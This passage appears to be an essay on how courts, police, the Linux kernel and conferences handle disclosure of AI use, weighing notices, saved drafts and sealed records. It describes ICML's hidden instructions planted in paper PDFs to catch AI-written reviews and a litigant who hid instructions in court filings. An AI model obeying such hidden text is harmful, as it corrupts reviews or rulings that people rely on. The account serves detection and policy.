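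The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* still asks contributors to describe their tools and prompts, which parts the tools affected and how they tested the result. Contributors must also be able to defend everything they submit, much as Ye would require of anyone who adopts an AI system's judgement. If they can't, a maintainer may reject the work without a detailed review.

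A court can't easily copy the kernel's approach. The kernel's developers can do without a notice because they have other ways to find out whether a contributor understands the work. A maintainer can question the contributor, run the code and refuse it before it takes effect. According to Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026), the project also has several AI models check each patch. The warehouse worker has no such checks, because she receives her ruling after the judge has signed it and can't ask him anything.

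### Judges who describe their own AI use

Sarah Smith, a trial judge in Madison County, Illinois, published a statement in August 2026 about how she uses AI. The National Law Review calls it one of the first known judicial orders of its kind in the state. Smith already required lawyers in her court to tell the other side if they used AI for certain tasks, such as summarising clients' records, and she thought it unfair to expect this of them but not of herself.

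In her statement, she describes AI as a "productivity tool" for administrative and drafting work, such as editing and summarising. She mainly uses CoCounsel, an AI tool from Westlaw, to research the law, organise complex cases and look for weaknesses in a ruling by testing it against earlier cases. She doesn't give AI tools confidential information. She says she never delegates decisions, including findings of fact and how the law applies to them.

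If Smith were hearing the warehouse worker's case, the worker would know that the judge might have read an AI summary of her evidence. She could put the manager's remark on the first page of her filing in case a summary left it out. But the statement covers Smith's practice in general, so the worker wouldn't know whether AI summarised her own file or whether a particular paragraph began as AI text.

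These rules combine the four parts in different ways:

| | Notice that someone used AI | What the AI system did | First draft saved | Person who vouches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California police reports** | On every report | Names the program, but not the parts it wrote | Yes | The officer, for the facts |
| **Linux kernel since October 2026** | No tag | Guidelines ask contributors to describe it | No | The contributor, for the whole patch |
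| **Judge Smith's statement** | For her court in general | Lists her usual uses and their limits | Not part of the statement, as reported | The judge, for every decision |

Smith hopes that openness will increase confidence in judges and reduce the stigma of using AI. But Judge Rodriguez, the district judge in *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, was less encouraged to be open. He told the *Wall Street Journal* about using AI in a case on Texas's election law, and the Fifth Circuit mentioned this when it decided the appeal in February 2026. The appeals judges weren't sure that he had meant the same case, but they warned that the public must not "perceive that federal judges outsource our judgment to AI tools", as quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy.

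The passage doesn't identify any mistake that AI caused. Its warning is partly about what the public might think, and a judge can avoid that problem by not disclosing AI use. The appeals court could comment on Rodriguez's use only because he had talked about it.

### The cost of admitting it

Journalists hide their AI use for similar reasons. Ye summarises a 2026 study by Xiao and colleagues, who interviewed managers, editors and reporters in Chinese newsrooms. The newsrooms widely used generative AI to draft, summarise, translate and edit, but reporters often avoided discussing their use with colleagues, who might see it as a sign of laziness or weak editorial standards. Ye points out that each person then sees only the others' finished work, so the newsroom never develops shared rules about which uses are acceptable.

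People may also find it easy not to disclose AI help because they don't think of an AI system as an author. Ye cites a 2024 paper by Draxler and colleagues, *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, whose subtitle reports that people "Do Not Perceive Ownership of AI-Generated Text But Self-Declare as Authors". A judge with this attitude could feel little ownership of a draft and still sign it without mentioning that an AI wrote it. But writers who sign a text don't have a judge's duty to decide, and the AI tools of 2024 were much weaker, so the finding may not apply to judges today.

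The newsroom interviews and the complaints from Linux developers are good evidence that people expect to lose credit by disclosing AI use, but much weaker evidence of how recipients react to the disclosure. A losing party may trust a ruling less if it carries an AI notice, or she may trust the judge more for being honest, as Smith hopes. Researchers could test this by showing people the same ruling with and without a notice, and varying whether they won or lost.

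Even if a notice lowers trust, that isn't always a reason to leave it out. A claimant who learns that a referee spent five minutes on an AI draft should probably trust the ruling less and consider an appeal. The harm comes when she also distrusts a judge who made the decision and used AI only to tidy up the wording. A notice that specifies how AI was used would reduce this problem, since research that Ye cites found that people give credit according to the type and amount of AI help and how much initiative the system took.

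A judge may have an incentive to hide her use of AI. Suppose that admitting it would harm her reputation by *s*, that exposure of hidden use would harm it by *F*, and that the chance of exposure is *q*. If she thinks only of her reputation, she does better to hide her AI use whenever *s* is greater than *q* × *F*. With a 1% chance of exposure, she does better to disclose only if exposure would do more than 100 times as much harm as admission. A rule can strengthen the incentive to disclose by raising the chance of exposure, for instance with saved drafts, or by reducing the harm from admitting AI use.

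Ye would rather let people disclose AI help without automatically losing credit. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, combines this approach with a penalty for nondisclosure. Its 2026 rules let authors and reviewers use AI if they disclose it and take responsibility for the output, but ICLR rejects papers that use AI extensively without disclosing it.

### Catching hidden use at ICML

In 2026, the machine-learning conference ICML planted hidden prompts to catch reviewers who broke its AI ban. Its detailed account of the method, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), explains that one set of rules banned AI completely, while another let reviewers use it to understand a paper and polish their wording. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive rules had to work under the ban.

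The organisers then hid an instruction in the PDF of every submitted paper for any AI system to include two particular phrases in its review. Software could read the instruction, but a person would not normally see it. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which allows more than 14 billion pairs, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to write both by accident. A person also checked every match, in case a reviewer was only mentioning the hidden text. The organisers calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one review.

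| Result at ICML 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reviews that broke the ban | 795 (about 1% of all reviews) |
| Reviewers who wrote them | 506 |
| Reviewers caught in more than half of their reviews | 51 |
| Papers the conference rejected as a penalty | 497 (about 2% of submissions) |

The organisers deleted the 795 reviews and removed the 51 repeat offenders from the reviewer pool. The 497 rejected papers belonged to 398 people whose reviewing duty was tied to their own submissions. Rejecting whole papers also penalised co-authors who had followed the rules.

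The true number of violations was almost certainly higher than 795. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. If the rate was exactly 80% and every offender pasted in the AI text unchanged, there would have been about 990 violations. That estimate excludes reviewers who rewrote the text or removed the instruction, and the method was public knowledge for nearly the whole review period. The organisers say the method may catch only the most careless offenders.

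The 1% also understates how often people broke their promise not to use AI, because it is a share of all reviews, including those by people who were allowed to use it.

A match proves that the reviewer used an AI system at some point while writing the review. As Ye objects, it doesn't show which judgements the reviewer delegated. Agarwal and colleagues say that they didn't judge quality or intent. The penalty can be fair punishment for a broken promise, but it doesn't measure how well anyone reviewed.

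A similar method caused complaints at another conference, NeurIPS, which forbids reviewers to upload papers to chatbots because the papers are confidential. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer argues that a trap that "presumes bad faith" damages the relationship peer review depends on. He also says he sometimes converts papers to Word files, which can make the hidden text visible. He saw an instruction in the first paper he reviewed, assumed that its authors had planted it to cheat, and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew his objection after finding another hidden instruction in the next paper.

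The NeurIPS organisers say they tell reviewers who notice the text not to hold it against the authors, but a reviewer who never asks could still reject a paper whose authors did nothing wrong. Nihar Shah, who led the work at ICML, replies that researchers there overwhelmingly supported the method because they were tired of reviews copied from chatbots. He is defending his own method, but the complaints The Transmitter quotes come from only a few people.

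A losing party in court can't safely set the same trap. The Connecticut plaintiff who hid instructions in court filings lost the right to file electronically. A neutral marker phrase would be less dishonest than an instruction to favour one side, but few people would risk annoying the judge in their own case to test one. A match wouldn't help much anyway, because a judge may be allowed to use AI for a summary or a first draft. It wouldn't show whether the judge considered the worker's evidence, which is what she needs to know.

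### Whether an AI draft should be as private as a clerk's

Many judges would object that the worker has never had a right to see the clerk's draft, so she shouldn't get to see the AI system's. A rule that exposed every draft would weaken the secrecy of deliberations, which Judge Sheehan relied on in the *ARIHQ* case. Axon's comparison with a word processor is a version of the same objection.

Comparing the AI system to a judge's clerk is most apt when the judge has already decided the case and only wants help with the wording. The comparison is less apt when the system proposes the outcome, because the draft may show that nobody had considered the case before the system produced an answer.

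Saved drafts could also settle disputes about who did the reasoning. In Michel Jeanniot's case, the AI tool's original output would have shown whether it had only added authorities to his award, as he says, or supplied a full set of reasons. An arbitrator who had done his own reasoning would have had good reason to keep that output.

Another objection is that labels become routine. If every ruling ends with a sentence about AI, readers will skip it, as they skip a website's terms and conditions. The Linux developer Thomas Gleixner half-joked that the kernel should have a "Not-assisted-by" tag instead, and a colleague said one would be useful for deciding whom to spend time helping. Where nearly everyone uses AI, readers would learn more from a statement that somebody didn't use it, if they had reason to believe it.

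A court could make its notices more informative by choosing among a few specific statements, such as that the judge decided before an AI system drafted the reasons, or that the judge had the draft at hand when deciding. The worker would then learn something she can't get from the ruling itself, though she would still have to take the judge's word for it unless somebody could check.

Logs create a more serious difficulty. One of the most useful things a judge could do with an AI system is ask it for the best argument against the ruling she has in mind. If she thinks the losing party will read the answer in an appeal, she may stop asking. Ye adds that process records can be used for surveillance, and that people who fear them have reason to use private tools instead of systems that keep logs. A strict logging rule could therefore leave the court with less information than it had before.

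California's rule avoids much of this by requiring police to keep the first draft and a short audit trail, but not every prompt and revision. A court could likewise save the first full AI draft, the model's name and version, and a record of when the judge received the draft and signed the ruling. If she says she decided before the AI draft, the court could also save a dated note of her decision. Her questions and discarded ideas would stay private.

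### Records that open only on appeal

Courts could protect deliberation further by sealing the record. Court staff would store it, and nobody else could open it unless a party appealed and pointed to a specific problem, such as a quotation that isn't in the file or a fact that neither side raised. An appeal judge would then read the record privately and share with both sides only what bears on the complaint.

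John LaPaglia, who accused his arbitrator of leaving the case to AI, could have met that test by pointing to the unexplained claim about Roblox. Under such a rule, he would not have needed ChatGPT's opinion of the arbitrator's style. The rule would also have helped the arbitrator if the record showed that he used no AI, or used it only to correct his grammar.

A judge must not control the record. When Judge Wingate took his faulty order off the public docket, the appeals court could read it only because the state's lawyers had kept a copy. A sealed record in a judge's own files would be even easier to lose, and nobody outside the judge's chambers would know it was missing.

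The drawback of sealing a draft is that the worker can't see it, so she depends on an appeal judge to notice what matters in it. She knows her case better than the appeal judge does, and she might spot at once that the draft had confused her manager with somebody else. If the ruling contains no obvious error, she may have nothing specific to point to, and the record will stay closed even if the original judge signed the draft without reading it.

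An inspector from outside the court could open a random sample of the records each year and publish the results without naming cases. The figures might include how often the final outcome differed from the draft's, how many invented facts remained when the judge signed, and how long judges spent on each draft.

A judge who wants to hide her AI use can still paste the file into a chatbot on her own phone and type the answer into the court's system. No saved draft would exist, and the record would list her as the sole author. The court can make this less tempting by offering an approved tool that is at least as good and by treating honest disclosure as normal. It can also punish false statements more severely than AI use, but it will usually discover them only when someone notices a chatbot's mistake.
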